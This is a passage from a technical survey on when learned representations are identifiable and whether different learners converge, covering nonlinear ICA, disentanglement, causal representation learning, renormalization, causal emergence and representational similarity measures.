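Suppose a model draws two independent numbers, Z1 and Z2, from a standard normal distribution, and makes an image of a dot with horizontal position Z1 and vertical position Z2. A second model draws W1 and W2 in the same way, then computes Z1 = (W1 + W2)/√2 and Z2 = (W1 − W2)/√2. Z1 and Z2 are still independent and standard normal, so both models produce the same images with the same probabilities, but W1 and W2 are the dot's positions along the two diagonals. Axes at any other angle would also give the same probabilities, so no number of images could provide evidence for one angle over another.

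*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves that a similar ambiguity exists for any fixed distribution of the latents. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent sources from a mixture of them. It succeeds if the mixture is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, but Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that recovery is impossible in general for nonlinear mixtures.

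Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) sharpened this result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if each of its latents follows a single factor in the world, such as an object's position or colour. They proved that for any two or more independent latents with a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions leave the latents' joint distribution unchanged but make every new latent depend on every old one. One can build such a function by mapping each latent's values to the same percentiles of a normal distribution, rotating the result and converting back. The images alone therefore can't determine whether a method's latents are disentangled or thoroughly mixed.

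They then checked whether practical methods do better than the theorem suggests. They trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress each input into a few latents and learn to reconstruct it. They tested six methods of pushing the latents towards independence, each at six strengths and with 50 random seeds, on seven image datasets with known factors. They scored the models on six measures of disentanglement. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the random seed, and a model with bad settings and a good seed often scored higher than one with good settings and a bad seed.

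There was also no reliable way to pick out the good runs without knowing the true factors. Settings that scored best on one measure and one data set matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same measure and data set. This fell to 59.3% on another data set, and to 54.9% when the measure changed too. The experiment is strong evidence that pressure towards independence is not enough to make learners agree, but weaker evidence about learners in richer surroundings, because the data were small sets of unlabelled still images and the learners could not act on the scene.

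### What restores identifiability

Khemakhem and colleagues add an observed variable u, such as a class label or the time of day. The latents are independent given u, but their distributions change with it. Suppose that the dot's horizontal position varies more by day than by night, while its vertical position varies equally at both times. The diagonal latents are then correlated by day, so a learner who requires independence at every time rejects them. If there are n latents and k numbers describe how the distribution of each one changes, the theorem requires nk + 1 sufficiently different values of u. It then fixes the latents up to a linear map and a transformation of each latent on its own, and in most cases the linear map reduces to a permutation. The exception is when the latents are Gaussian and only their averages change with u, because rotated latents then remain independent and the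 data can't distinguish them from the originals.

In a test on artificial data with five latents and 40 time segments, the latents their method recovered had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. Three methods that did not use the time segment failed. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) notes that the past values of a time series can also serve as u.

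A theorem by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics*, uses random disturbances instead. A bridge obeys the same mechanics in all conditions, but wind and traffic shake it by different amounts. In each of two environments, e = 1 and e = 2, a hidden state z follows

dz = f(z) dt + G_e dW,

where f is the part of the motion common to both environments, dW is random noise, and G_e determines the size of the noise. The observer sees only x = g(z), for an unknown function g. The theorem assumes the following:

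1. The function g is invertible, and both g and its inverse are twice continuously differentiable.
2. In each environment, the noise in each latent has a positive variance and is independent of the noise in the others.
3. The ratio of a latent's noise variance in the second environment to that in the first is different for every latent.
4. The function f is continuous, and the equation determines the probabilities of the paths, which are themselves continuous.

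If another model of this kind gives the same probabilities to the observed paths in both environments, its latents must equal Lz + c, where L only permutes and rescales the latents and c is a constant.

The third assumption is needed to rule out the diagonal latents. Suppose two latents both have noise of variance 1 in the first environment. The diagonal latents also have independent noise of variance 1, so this environment cannot exclude them. If the variances in the second environment are 4 and 1, the noise in the diagonal latents has a correlation of 0.6 there, which violates the second assumption. If both variances are 4, the noise in the diagonal latents is independent there too, so neither environment excludes them.

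The proof generalises this. After rescaling, all the noise in the first environment has variance 1, and any rival coordinates can differ from the true ones at each point only by a rotation or reflection. The second environment excludes all of these except swaps and changes of sign. Since one can't get from one of these to another in small steps, the same one must apply everywhere, which also excludes curved coordinates. Two latents that respond to every change in the same proportion remain mixed, although their ratios would rarely coincide exactly by accident. The method also does not help if the noise in the true latents is correlated.

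In many systems the latents also cause one another. Causal representation learning tries to recover both the latents and the graph of causes among them, typically from interventions, which change how one or more latents are generated. A perfect, or hard, intervention cuts a latent off from its causes. According to *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023), two latents can be identified from one environment without interventions and one perfect intervention on each latent. For any number of latents, two different perfect interventions on each one suffice. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and Shanmugam, 2024) allows interventions on several unknown latents at once if the observations are a linear mixture of the latents. Hard interventions then identify the latents fully, whereas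 soft ones, which only change how a latent depends on its causes, leave each latent mixed with those that influence it.

The number of environments this takes depends on the assumptions. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) proves that about log d environments can be enough for d latents, which is as few as would be needed even if every latent were visible. *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023) doesn't restrict what changes between environments, and it leaves an ambiguity that it proves is unavoidable in that setting.

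Sparsity can help remove a linear ambiguity. If only one of two latents is usually active, the data lie mostly along two lines, and describing the data with any other axes makes both latents active at once. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives two ways to get from a linear ambiguity to the individual latents in networks trained on labels, depending on how the data arise and how much room the network has.

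Another option is to restrict the network. Nelson and colleagues prove that if the later layers of a network hardly stretch or compress distances, separate training runs learn nearly the same representation in an earlier layer, up to a rotation, reflection and shift. Linear independent component analysis can then remove most of the rotation. An ordinary autoencoder followed by this analysis achieved state-of-the-art disentanglement on artificial benchmarks. The result doesn't contradict Locatello and colleagues' theorem, since most of the functions in that theorem distort distances, and a restricted network could not undo the distortion. Showing that the latents match the true factors also requires assuming that the process that generated the data hardly distorts distances.

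### When equal predictions imply equal representations

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far. In its last layer, it represents the text x as a list of m numbers, f(x), and each possible token y as another list, g(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) showed that such models are identifiable up to a linear map, meaning that if two models with the same m give every token the same probability in every context, then f(x) in one is a fixed invertible matrix times f(x) in the other.

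The reason is simple. For any two tokens y and y0,

log p(y|x) − log p(y0|x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y0)),

which is a linear equation for f(x). With m suitably different tokens there are m equations for m unknowns, so the probabilities determine f(x) once the token vectors are known. The condition is that neither the text vectors nor the differences between token vectors leave any of the m dimensions unused. The early language model GPT-2 easily met it, with about 50,000 tokens and m in the order of a thousand. The two networks may have entirely different architectures below the last layer.

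This argument requires exact agreement, and separately trained models never agree exactly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their representations. The construction places each label's examples in a cluster, rearranges the clusters in the second model, and then makes both models increasingly confident. In a simulation, the divergence fell by a factor of several thousand, but the representations remained nearly uncorrelated.

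This is possible because the KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely outcomes. If one model gives the label "spaceship" a probability of one in a million for a photo of a cat, and another gives it one in a billion, the difference adds less than 0.00001 bits to the divergence. But the equations above use the logarithms of these probabilities, which differ by about 10 bits.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in real networks that classify photographs. In one training run the cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in another between those for cars and horses. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so they were more similar in performance than in predictions. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) makes the general point that equal scores do not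 imply equal predictions, and equal predictions do not by themselves imply equal representations. Nielsen's networks also had only two dimensions for ten classes. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks agreed more.

A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), identifies a better measure of closeness, the logit distance. This is the typical difference between two models' centred log-probabilities, with every label weighted equally. If it is small enough, the models' representations must be nearly linear functions of each other. The KL divergence also gives a bound if no probability falls below some minimum τ, but the squared logit distance may then be as large as 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor is more than 20 million.

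They tested the difference by training student networks to imitate a teacher on bird images. The teacher's representation also encoded 33 visual attributes, such as crest colour. The table gives the accuracy of linear classifiers that predict the attributes from the representation, and the average correlation between student and teacher after the best linear matching.

| Network | Accuracy on bird class | Accuracy on attributes | Linear similarity to teacher |
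|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student that matches the KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student that matches log-probabilities | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |

Guessing would score 3% on the attributes. The first student therefore learned the task without keeping the teacher's concepts in a linearly readable form, though it may have kept them in another. Nielsen and colleagues had not yet run such experiments on language models. Ordinary training minimises a loss equivalent to the KL divergence, so these theorems can't explain whatever similarity separately trained networks show. Something else must contribute to it, perhaps how networks learn early in training.

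### Known model, unknown values

Even a fully identified model can leave the values of its latents undetermined. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) traces this problem to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who explained correlations among test scores by a general intelligence factor, g. In a review of Spearman's 1927 book, Wilson pointed out that more than one variable could serve as g. In the model, each score is a multiple of g plus a part specific to that test. With p tests there are p scores but p + 1 hidden quantities, so the scores can't determine them all.

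For example, suppose that three tests each have a correlation of 0.5 with g. The best estimate of g from the scores captures only half of its variance. The rest of g is uncorrelated with every score, so reversing its sign gives a second variable that satisfies the model exactly as well. The two candidates are uncorrelated with each other, and someone who ranks high on one may be average on the other. With 100 such tests, any two candidates have a correlation of at least 0.94.

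Piaggio showed in the 1930s that the undetermined part disappears as the number of tests grows without limit. Peeters extends this to several factors and several ways of measuring the indeterminacy. The statistician David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that the indeterminacy is just ordinary uncertainty about a hidden quantity, and that one can handle it by stating a probability distribution. Peeters replies that the distribution describes the indeterminacy without removing it, and that only more observables help. The dispute matters little for translation between two people, because on either view three tests are not enough for one person to work out the other's value of g.

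In natural latent terms, g is an exact mediator but, with few tests, a very poor redund. If the observables are instead two batches of 100 tests, each batch gives a good estimate of g. Like the bias of Carol's coin, g is then natural relative to the amount of information the batches share.

### How the assumptions compare

Identifiability theorems recover all the latents by restricting the form of both learners' models. The translation theorem for natural latents barely restricts Bob's model but covers only one special latent.

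| Theorem | What the learners must share | What else it assumes | What matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary variable | Predictions of the data for each value of u, and a form of model | Latents independent given u, with enough variation | Usually every latent, up to order and a transformation of each |
| Two noise environments | Predictions in both environments, and a form of model | Independent noise, with distinct variance ratios | Every latent, up to order, scale and a shift |
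| Next-token prediction | All predictions, and the size of the last layer | No unused dimensions | The whole last layer, up to a linear map |
| Natural latents | Predictions of X1 and X2 | Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latents are a mediator | Alice's latent, as a function of Bob's |

The two approaches differ in whether they can single out one set of axes. Suppose X1 and X2 are two nearly exact photographs of the same dot. The dot's position is close to a natural latent in the relative sense, and rotating the axes only relabels its values. The theorem for natural latents therefore can't single out horizontal and vertical positions over diagonal ones, or speed and temperature over two mixtures of them. Changes between environments can single out one set, much as condensation separates speed from temperature when different observables depend on each.

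The theorem for next-token predictors also gives a translation that is easy to find. Someone with access to both models' last layers could estimate the matrix from slightly more than m examples, whereas the function that translates a natural latent may be impractical to compute. The theorem's guarantee, like that of natural latents, can still fail if the models disagree slightly about rare events.

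## Macroscopic variables in physics and in causal models

The theorems about natural latents, condensation and identifiability apply only if the world has a suitable structure. The best evidence that much of the world has this structure comes from physics. For example, a cubic centimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules, but its temperature, pressure and composition are enough to predict nearly all of its large-scale behaviour.

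### Why a few variables describe a gas

Chaos quickly makes the exact state of a gas useless for prediction. An air molecule travels about 70 nanometres between collisions, several hundred times its own radius, so each collision magnifies a small error in its direction several hundredfold. An error of one part in 10²⁰ makes the direction completely unknown after about eight collisions, or roughly a billionth of a second.

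Collisions only pass energy and momentum from one molecule to another, so they can't scramble these quantities in the same way. Without chemical reactions, collisions don't change the number of molecules either. Since molecules interact only at very short range, the energy in a region can change only through its boundary, which takes longer in a larger region. In still air, a warm patch one centimetre wide fades in about 5 seconds, and a patch one metre wide in about 13 hours. For nearly all of that time, the only useful differences between one patch and the next are in their conserved quantities. Physicists therefore describe a moving fluid by the density, the temperature and the three components of velocity in each small region.

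Short-range interactions also keep regions nearly independent of one another. Only about 0.004% of the molecules in the cubic centimetre are within one collision distance of its surface. This is the physical reason temperature is an approximate natural latent over separate chunks of gas.

The laws of motion work equally well in reverse, so the argument also assumes that the gas did not start in a finely tuned state that would unscramble itself. That assumption is about the history of the universe, which all observers share.

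Some materials have no such gap between fast and slow variables. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, discuss glass, which is brittle under a sudden stress but flows like a liquid under a very slow one. Spin glasses are magnetic materials whose atoms pull on one another in conflicting ways, and their response to an oscillating magnetic field varies with the field's frequency across sixteen orders of magnitude. Such a material can get stuck in a huge number of arrangements, some for far longer than others. Physicists can still predict its behaviour from the probabilities of these arrangements, but the list is enormous. Wentworth claimed abstractability only for most physical systems, and these materials are exceptions.

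### Renormalization

Renormalization is a way of calculating how the description of a system changes as one removes detail step by step. The simplest example is the one-dimensional Ising chain, a row of spins that each point up (+1) or down (−1). The probability of a whole row is proportional to

exp(K · Σ sᵢsᵢ₊₁),

where K is the strength of the coupling between neighbours divided by the temperature. A large K makes neighbours likely to agree.

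To remove every second spin, one adds up the probabilities for its two possible values. If the spins on either side of it agree, the sum contains the factor e²ᴷ + e⁻²ᴷ, and if they disagree, the factor is 2. The ratio of the two factors is cosh 2K. If the remaining spins formed an ordinary Ising chain with coupling K′, the ratio would be e²ᴷ′. The two are equal when

tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

The thinned-out chain is therefore exactly an Ising chain with a weaker coupling. If K = 1, tanh K is 0.76 and neighbours agree 88% of the time. After one step tanh K′ is 0.58, so K′ is 0.66 and the remaining neighbours agree 79% of the time. After a second step the coupling is 0.35 and neighbours agree 67% of the time. Further steps bring the coupling towards zero, where each spin is an independent coin flip. The original chain behaves like a game of telephone with a 12% error rate per player, so no information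 about a spin survives over long distances.

In one dimension this happens at every temperature above absolute zero. On a square grid, repeated coarse-graining again leads to independent spins if K is small, but to a grid on which nearly all the spins agree if K is large. At the critical point between them, where K is about 0.441, the large-scale statistics stay the same from step to step. Aligned spins then form clusters of every size, and the correlation between two spins falls as a power of their distance instead of exponentially.

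On a grid, removing spins also creates new couplings between more distant spins and among groups of spins, so one has to track many coupling strengths. Near the critical point, nearly all of them shrink at every step. The only two independent quantities that grow are the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of any outside magnetic field. Physicists call these the relevant variables.

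This explains why very different materials behave alike near their critical points. As a fluid approaches its critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and vapour falls to zero roughly as the 0.326 power of the distance from that temperature. The magnetization of certain magnets falls to zero with the same power, even though their atoms sit in a crystal and the fluid's molecules move freely. Physicists call this similarity between materials universality, while the universality hypothesis of Chan and colleagues is about similarity between learners. The physical result helps the hypothesis by showing that a large-scale description can be almost independent of the details beneath it.

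### Searching for the relevant variables

In these examples, physicists chose which variables to keep. In 2018 Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel used a neural network to make this choice. The network summarised a small block of spins in a few binary variables, and was trained to maximise the mutual information between this summary and the spins beyond a buffer zone around the block. For the Ising model on a grid, it learned to use the block's overall magnetization, which the physicist Leo Kadanoff had chosen by intuition in the 1960s. They also tested a model of domino-like tiles on a grid, to which they added random spins that varied strongly but had no effect far away. The network ignored these spins and found the variables used in the established theory of the tiles.

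This is a practical version of Wentworth's early idea of keeping the information that is relevant at a distance. The target is the rest of the system, so nobody has to specify a question in advance, but a person still chooses the block size, the buffer width and the number of summary variables.

Another line of work examines how much a model's predictions depend on each of its parameters. In 2013 Benjamin Machta, James Sethna and two colleagues studied particles that hop up to three places left or right along a line, with one parameter for each of the seven possible moves. Over a single hop, all seven parameters affect the observations. After many hops, the positions form a bell curve that depends almost entirely on three combinations of the parameters: the rate at which particles appear or disappear, the average drift and the speed of spreading. The team found a similar reduction in an Ising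 model with 13 parameters. Sethna and other colleagues had earlier found that the predictions of 17 models from systems biology were far more sensitive to a few parameter combinations than to the rest.

These results help explain how people could predict the spread of heat long before they knew about atoms. But they imply that two learners can disagree about most of the parameters and still make nearly the same predictions, so agreement at the large scale is weak evidence of agreement about the details.

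### Does coarse-graining depend on the observer?

Many physicists have held that macroscopic variables depend on the interests of whoever uses them. Grad (1961) wrote that the right choice of entropy depends on the phenomena under study, the available precision and the user's interests. In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies*, Jaynes (1965) agreed with Eugene Wigner's remark that entropy is an anthropomorphic concept, arguing that it is a property of the experiments people choose to perform on a system.

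In a later essay on the mixing of gases, Jaynes imagined two kinds of argon that nobody can tell apart. When they mix, nothing measurable happens, so physicists assign the process no change in entropy. Then someone discovers a solvent, "whifnium", that dissolves only one of the two kinds. Physicists can now use it to extract work from the mixing, up to about 1,700 joules per mole at room temperature for equal amounts. They would now say that the same mixing raises the entropy, though the gases are no different from before.

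The same objection reappeared in 2026 as an argument against the natural abstractions hypothesis. Counting the microscopic states of a gas requires dividing the continuous range of positions and velocities into cells, and the size of the cells is arbitrary. However, with a fixed number of molecules, changing the cell size adds the same constant to the entropy of every macroscopic state. This does not affect the entropy differences that experiments measure or which variables predict the gas's behaviour.

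Renormalization also lets the physicist choose how to group spins, but the system limits which choices work. Keeping every second spin works perfectly for the chain, but the corresponding rule on a grid can't reproduce the critical point. The remaining spins have the same correlations as before but are closer together in units of the new grid, so their statistics can't match those of the original. Groupings that do work can lead to different couplings, but they agree on how the system behaves near its critical point.

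Shalizi and Moore give a more general reply. They point out that if entropy were only a measure of ignorance, an ice cube would melt when someone became sufficiently ignorant of it. In their account, the observer chooses what to measure, and the system's dynamics determine the macroscopic states given that choice. Two measurement histories belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for all future measurements. These states form the unique coarsest grouping of histories that loses no predictive information about the measurements.

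This procedure can add variables or remove them. The response of a piece of iron to a magnetic field depends on the fields it experienced in the past, so an observer who records only the current field makes poor predictions. Also recording the magnetization removes the dependence on history. In some liquid crystals, the rod-shaped molecules have no distinguishable head or tail. An observer who records which way they point can merge opposite directions, because they lead to the same future.

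Shalizi and Moore also compare levels of description by the fraction of a state's information that helps to predict the next state. In a cubic centimetre of argon whose temperature, pressure and number of atoms are fixed, only the internal energy fluctuates. Specifying that energy takes 33.3 bits, and 28.9 of them (87%) help to predict the energy a millisecond later. Specifying the exact microscopic state takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them help to predict the state a nanosecond later. Anyone who chose the same variables and time steps would get the same figures.

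*Generalized Stat Mech* derives a version of the second law of thermodynamics that shows why some macroscopic variables are better than others. It assumes that each macroscopic state determines the next one, and does not rely on conserved energy. If the microscopic laws are reversible, different microscopic states never merge. So if macroscopic state A always leads to B, then B contains at least as many microscopic states as A, and entropy cannot fall. An arbitrary set of variables would usually fail to determine its own future, so the argument would not apply to it.

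Two observers with different instruments may still arrive at different variables. Someone who measures local densities arrives at the variables of fluid dynamics, and someone who measures only totals arrives at those of thermodynamics. The first can add up the densities to recover what the second knows. Similarly, a chemist with whifnium has an extra variable but keeps the old ones. Measuring the pressure and volume of a fixed quantity of ideal gas gives the same macroscopic states as measuring its temperature and entropy. But Shalizi and Moore note that two sets of measurements can also divide the microscopic states in incompatible ways, so that neither observer can recover the other's variables. The physics of gases therefore supports convergence among observers whose instruments respond to similar things, and less clearly among others.

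### Grouping states by their effects

A variable that predicts well may still be a poor guide to action. Eberhardt, a philosopher of science, illustrates this with total cholesterol, an example from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Total cholesterol includes HDL and LDL, which have different effects on heart disease. The effect of raising the total by a given amount therefore depends on which kind increased. If both had the same effect, one could treat the total itself as a cause.

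Krzysztof Chalupka, Eberhardt and Pietro Perona turned this idea into a method for learning macrovariables, called causal feature learning. Let x be a detailed state, such as all the pixels of an image, and Y an effect of interest, such as an animal's response. Two states x and x′ belong together if

P(Y | do(x)) = P(Y | do(x′)),

where do(x) means that an experimenter sets the state to x instead of merely observing it. The macrovariable is the label of the group.

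Suppose a horizontal bar in an image makes an animal respond, while a vertical bar tends to appear only when the animal is already alert. In passive observation both bars predict the response, so the images fall into four groups, one for each combination of bars. Chalupka and his colleagues proved that, except when probabilities happen to coincide, images with the same observed probability of a response also have the same causal effect on it. The learner therefore needs to experiment with only one image from each group. Adding or removing the vertical bar makes no difference to the response, so the four groups merge into two, with and without a horizontal bar.

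They also applied the method to records of winds and sea-surface temperatures over the Pacific, and it found groups corresponding to El Niño and La Niña without labels. Because the data were only observational, the groups were only candidates for causal variables. But climate scientists already used these categories, so the result is modest evidence for human-compatibility. The groups depend on the chosen effect Y. For example, images that affect an animal in the same way may affect a camera differently. A causal macrovariable is therefore a natural abstraction only if the same grouping works for many effects.

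In many cases one wants a whole model of macrovariables to be consistent with the detailed model underneath. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here L is the detailed model, H is the simpler one, i is an intervention on L, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on H. Run gives a model's outcome, and τ translates detailed outcomes into simple ones. Intervening on the detailed model and then translating the outcome must give the same result as making the matching intervention on the simpler model. For example, a small neural network with 13 variables has a simple logic circuit as a causal abstraction. Two of the network's hidden units together represent whether the first two inputs are equal.

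This condition does not determine which variables to use. Geiger and colleagues note that any one-to-one recoding of a model's variables satisfies it, provided one also translates the interventions. The earlier problem of how to divide the world into observables therefore becomes the problem of which interventions count as basic.

### Causal emergence

In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel proposes choosing a level of description by the strength of its causal relationships. He measures this strength by setting the system to each of its states with equal probability and calculating the mutual information between that state and the next one, which he calls the effective information. Causal emergence occurs when a coarse-grained description has more effective information than the detailed one.

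The 2023 survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* gives an example with four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each move to one of those three states with equal probability, and state 4 always stays where it is. If all four starting states are equally likely, so are all four next states, and the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. Given the starting state, the uncertainty is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits in three cases out of four and zero in the other, or 1.19 bits on average. The effective information is the difference, 0.81 bits. Merging states 1, 2 and 3 leaves two states, each of which always stays the same. If these two are equally likely, the effective information is 1 bit.

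The merged description scores higher because it leaves out the random movement among the first three states. As the number of states in the merged group grows, the effective information of the detailed description approaches zero, while the merged description stays at 1 bit. Hoel compares this to error-correcting codes, which let people send messages reliably over a noisy channel by using only some of the possible signals.

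Critics argue that the gain comes from the choice of starting probabilities. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, calls it a normalization issue. In the four-state example, equal probabilities for the detailed states give the merged state a probability of 3/4, but the coarse calculation gives it 1/2. If the coarse calculation uses 3/4 and 1/4 instead, the merged description provides 0.81 bits, the same as the detailed one, and the gain disappears. The gain also disappears if state 4 has probability 1/2 and each of the others 1/6, because the detailed description then provides 1 bit too. When the two sets of probabilities match, the detailed description never provides less information than the merged one, because anyone who knows the exact state also knows its group.

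Hoel replies that experimenters do not choose interventions this way. To measure how a light switch affects a bulb, they give "on" and "off" equal weight, regardless of how many atomic arrangements each has. In *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, Comolatti and Hoel (2022) found gains with many other measures of causation and with several choices of starting probabilities. The exception was overall effective information under the observed probabilities, which showed no gain, as Aaronson's argument implies. Hoel's reply is reasonable if the aim is to describe the experiments people perform, but those experiments presuppose a choice of macrovariables.

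Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, add that Hoel's macrovariables can be ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol. Suppose state 3 has a 10% chance of moving to state 4, while states 1 and 2 still have none. Merging all three still gives the highest effective information, 0.89 bits against 0.73 for the detailed description. But setting the system to the merged state now has no definite effect, because the chance of moving to state 4 is either zero or 10%, depending on the original state. Hoel's calculation averages these to 3.3%. Causal feature learning would keep state 3 separate if the effect of interest were a move to state 4. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports that later work on effective information also requires the macroscopic states to predict the microscopic ones to a set accuracy. It adds that a usable coarse-graining must also reproduce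 the system's dynamics at the macroscopic level.

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) revises the theory by discarding coarse-grainings whose dynamics are inconsistent with the detailed system and dropping the search for a single best level. One version of its new score is the effective information divided by its largest possible value, log₂ n for n states. In the original four-state example, merging two of the first three states raises the score from 0.41 to 0.58, and merging all three raises it to 1. Each step counts as a separate causal contribution, so a system can have important structure at several levels.

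Hoel also reports gains when the starting probabilities match across levels. In his example, eight states form two groups of four, and each state moves at random within its group. The effective information is 1 bit at both levels, so there is no emergence under the original theory. The new score rises from 0.33 to 1 because the maximum is 3 bits for eight states and 1 bit for two. This gain still comes from a form of normalization, and reflects how predicting a group is easier than predicting an exact state.

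The dispute barely affects which variable one would choose in the four-state example. The joint probability table for the current and next states has two blocks, and the two states are independent within each block. The group label is therefore an exact natural latent between one moment and the next, for any starting probabilities that allow both groups. Changing those probabilities changes only the amount of information in the label, which is 0.81 bits in Aaronson's calculation and 1 bit in Hoel's.

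## Whether trained neural networks converge

Even if much of the world has compact summaries, as physics suggests, learners may not find them. Researchers can test whether they do by training many neural networks separately and comparing their representations, the patterns of internal activity that encode inputs. A network encodes each input as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the same position in two networks' lists usually means different things. Most measures therefore compare how the inputs relate to one another, for example whether two photographs with similar encodings in one network also have similar encodings in the other.

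### Measures of similarity

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) summarises all these relations in one score. Suppose the rows of X contain one network's encodings of n inputs, the rows of Y contain the other's, and every column has an average of zero. The simplest version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the networks differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if no column of X correlates with any column of Y.

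The overlap of nearest neighbours compares which inputs are closest to each other in two networks and ignores the exact distances. For each input, one lists the k closest inputs in each network and calculates the share that appear on both lists. The score is the average share over all inputs.

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a simple new layer, and train only that layer. If the combined network performs well, the two representations are compatible. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews the results. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise places and kept good performance, though early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Bansal and colleagues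 later found that networks trained without labels match networks trained with them.

Eight photographs are enough to show how all three measures can mislead. Four show cats and four show cars, and two networks encode each photograph as a single number:

| Photograph | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Black cat facing left | 0 | 0 |
| Black cat facing right | 1 | 3 |
| White cat facing left | 3 | 1 |
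| White cat facing right | 4 | 4 |
| The four cars, in the same order | 20, 21, 23, 24 | 20, 23, 21, 24 |

Network A puts cats of the same colour together, and network B puts cats facing the same way together. Their CKA is 0.98 because the large gap between cats and cars dominates the calculation. The overlap of nearest neighbours is 0 if k is 1, but 1 if k is 3, because each cat's three nearest neighbours are the other three cats. Stitching would also indicate perfect agreement if the later layers only had to distinguish cats from cars.

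Unrelated networks can also get high similarity scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA of two independent representations grows with the number of values per input, d, relative to the number of inputs, n. For pure noise it is about d/(n + d), so with 1,024 inputs CKA is 0.5 at 1,024 values per input and 0.89 at 8,192. The overlap expected by chance between two sets of k nearest neighbours is only k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

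Many studies also compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 30-layer networks have 900 pairs of layers, and the best of 900 chance scores is higher than a typical one. Larger networks tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores can rise with size even if their representations do not become more alike.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

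The platonic representation hypothesis, a version of the convergence claim for neural networks, is that networks with different objectives, training data and types of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on many visual tasks had similar representations, while those of weaker models varied more. They then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured what fraction of each item's ten nearest neighbours a vision model and a language model shared. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. But the highest average score was only 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether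 this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons for convergence. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to learn simple solutions. The argument about tasks resembles Wentworth's argument that one summary can be used to answer a large class of questions.

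Huh and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument for convergence in networks that learn to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. In the ideal case, the similarity of two encodings equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how many times as often the two observations occur together as chance predicts. If dogs and leads occur together eight times as often as chance predicts, that logarithm is 3 bits whether the network learns from pictures or from sentences. The argument assumes that every picture and every sentence identifies the underlying event exactly. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so the argument supports only partial agreement. They also found that the co-occurrence of colours in images and in text gave roughly the same arrangement of colours, which resembled human perception.

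### Corrections for chance and coarseness

Gröger and colleagues tested how much of this trend was due to chance similarity by repeating the comparison for 204 pairs of vision and language models. They shuffled the captions among the pictures, recorded the best score over all layers, and kept only the part of each real score that exceeded what shuffled pairs usually reach. This correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

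*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways at once, because it covers the whole set of inputs and also depends on distances. The paper introduced a measure that covers the whole set but ignores distances. For each model, the measure links all the inputs with the shortest possible network of connections, then counts the connections that two models share. This measure also rose with capability, and its correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.97.

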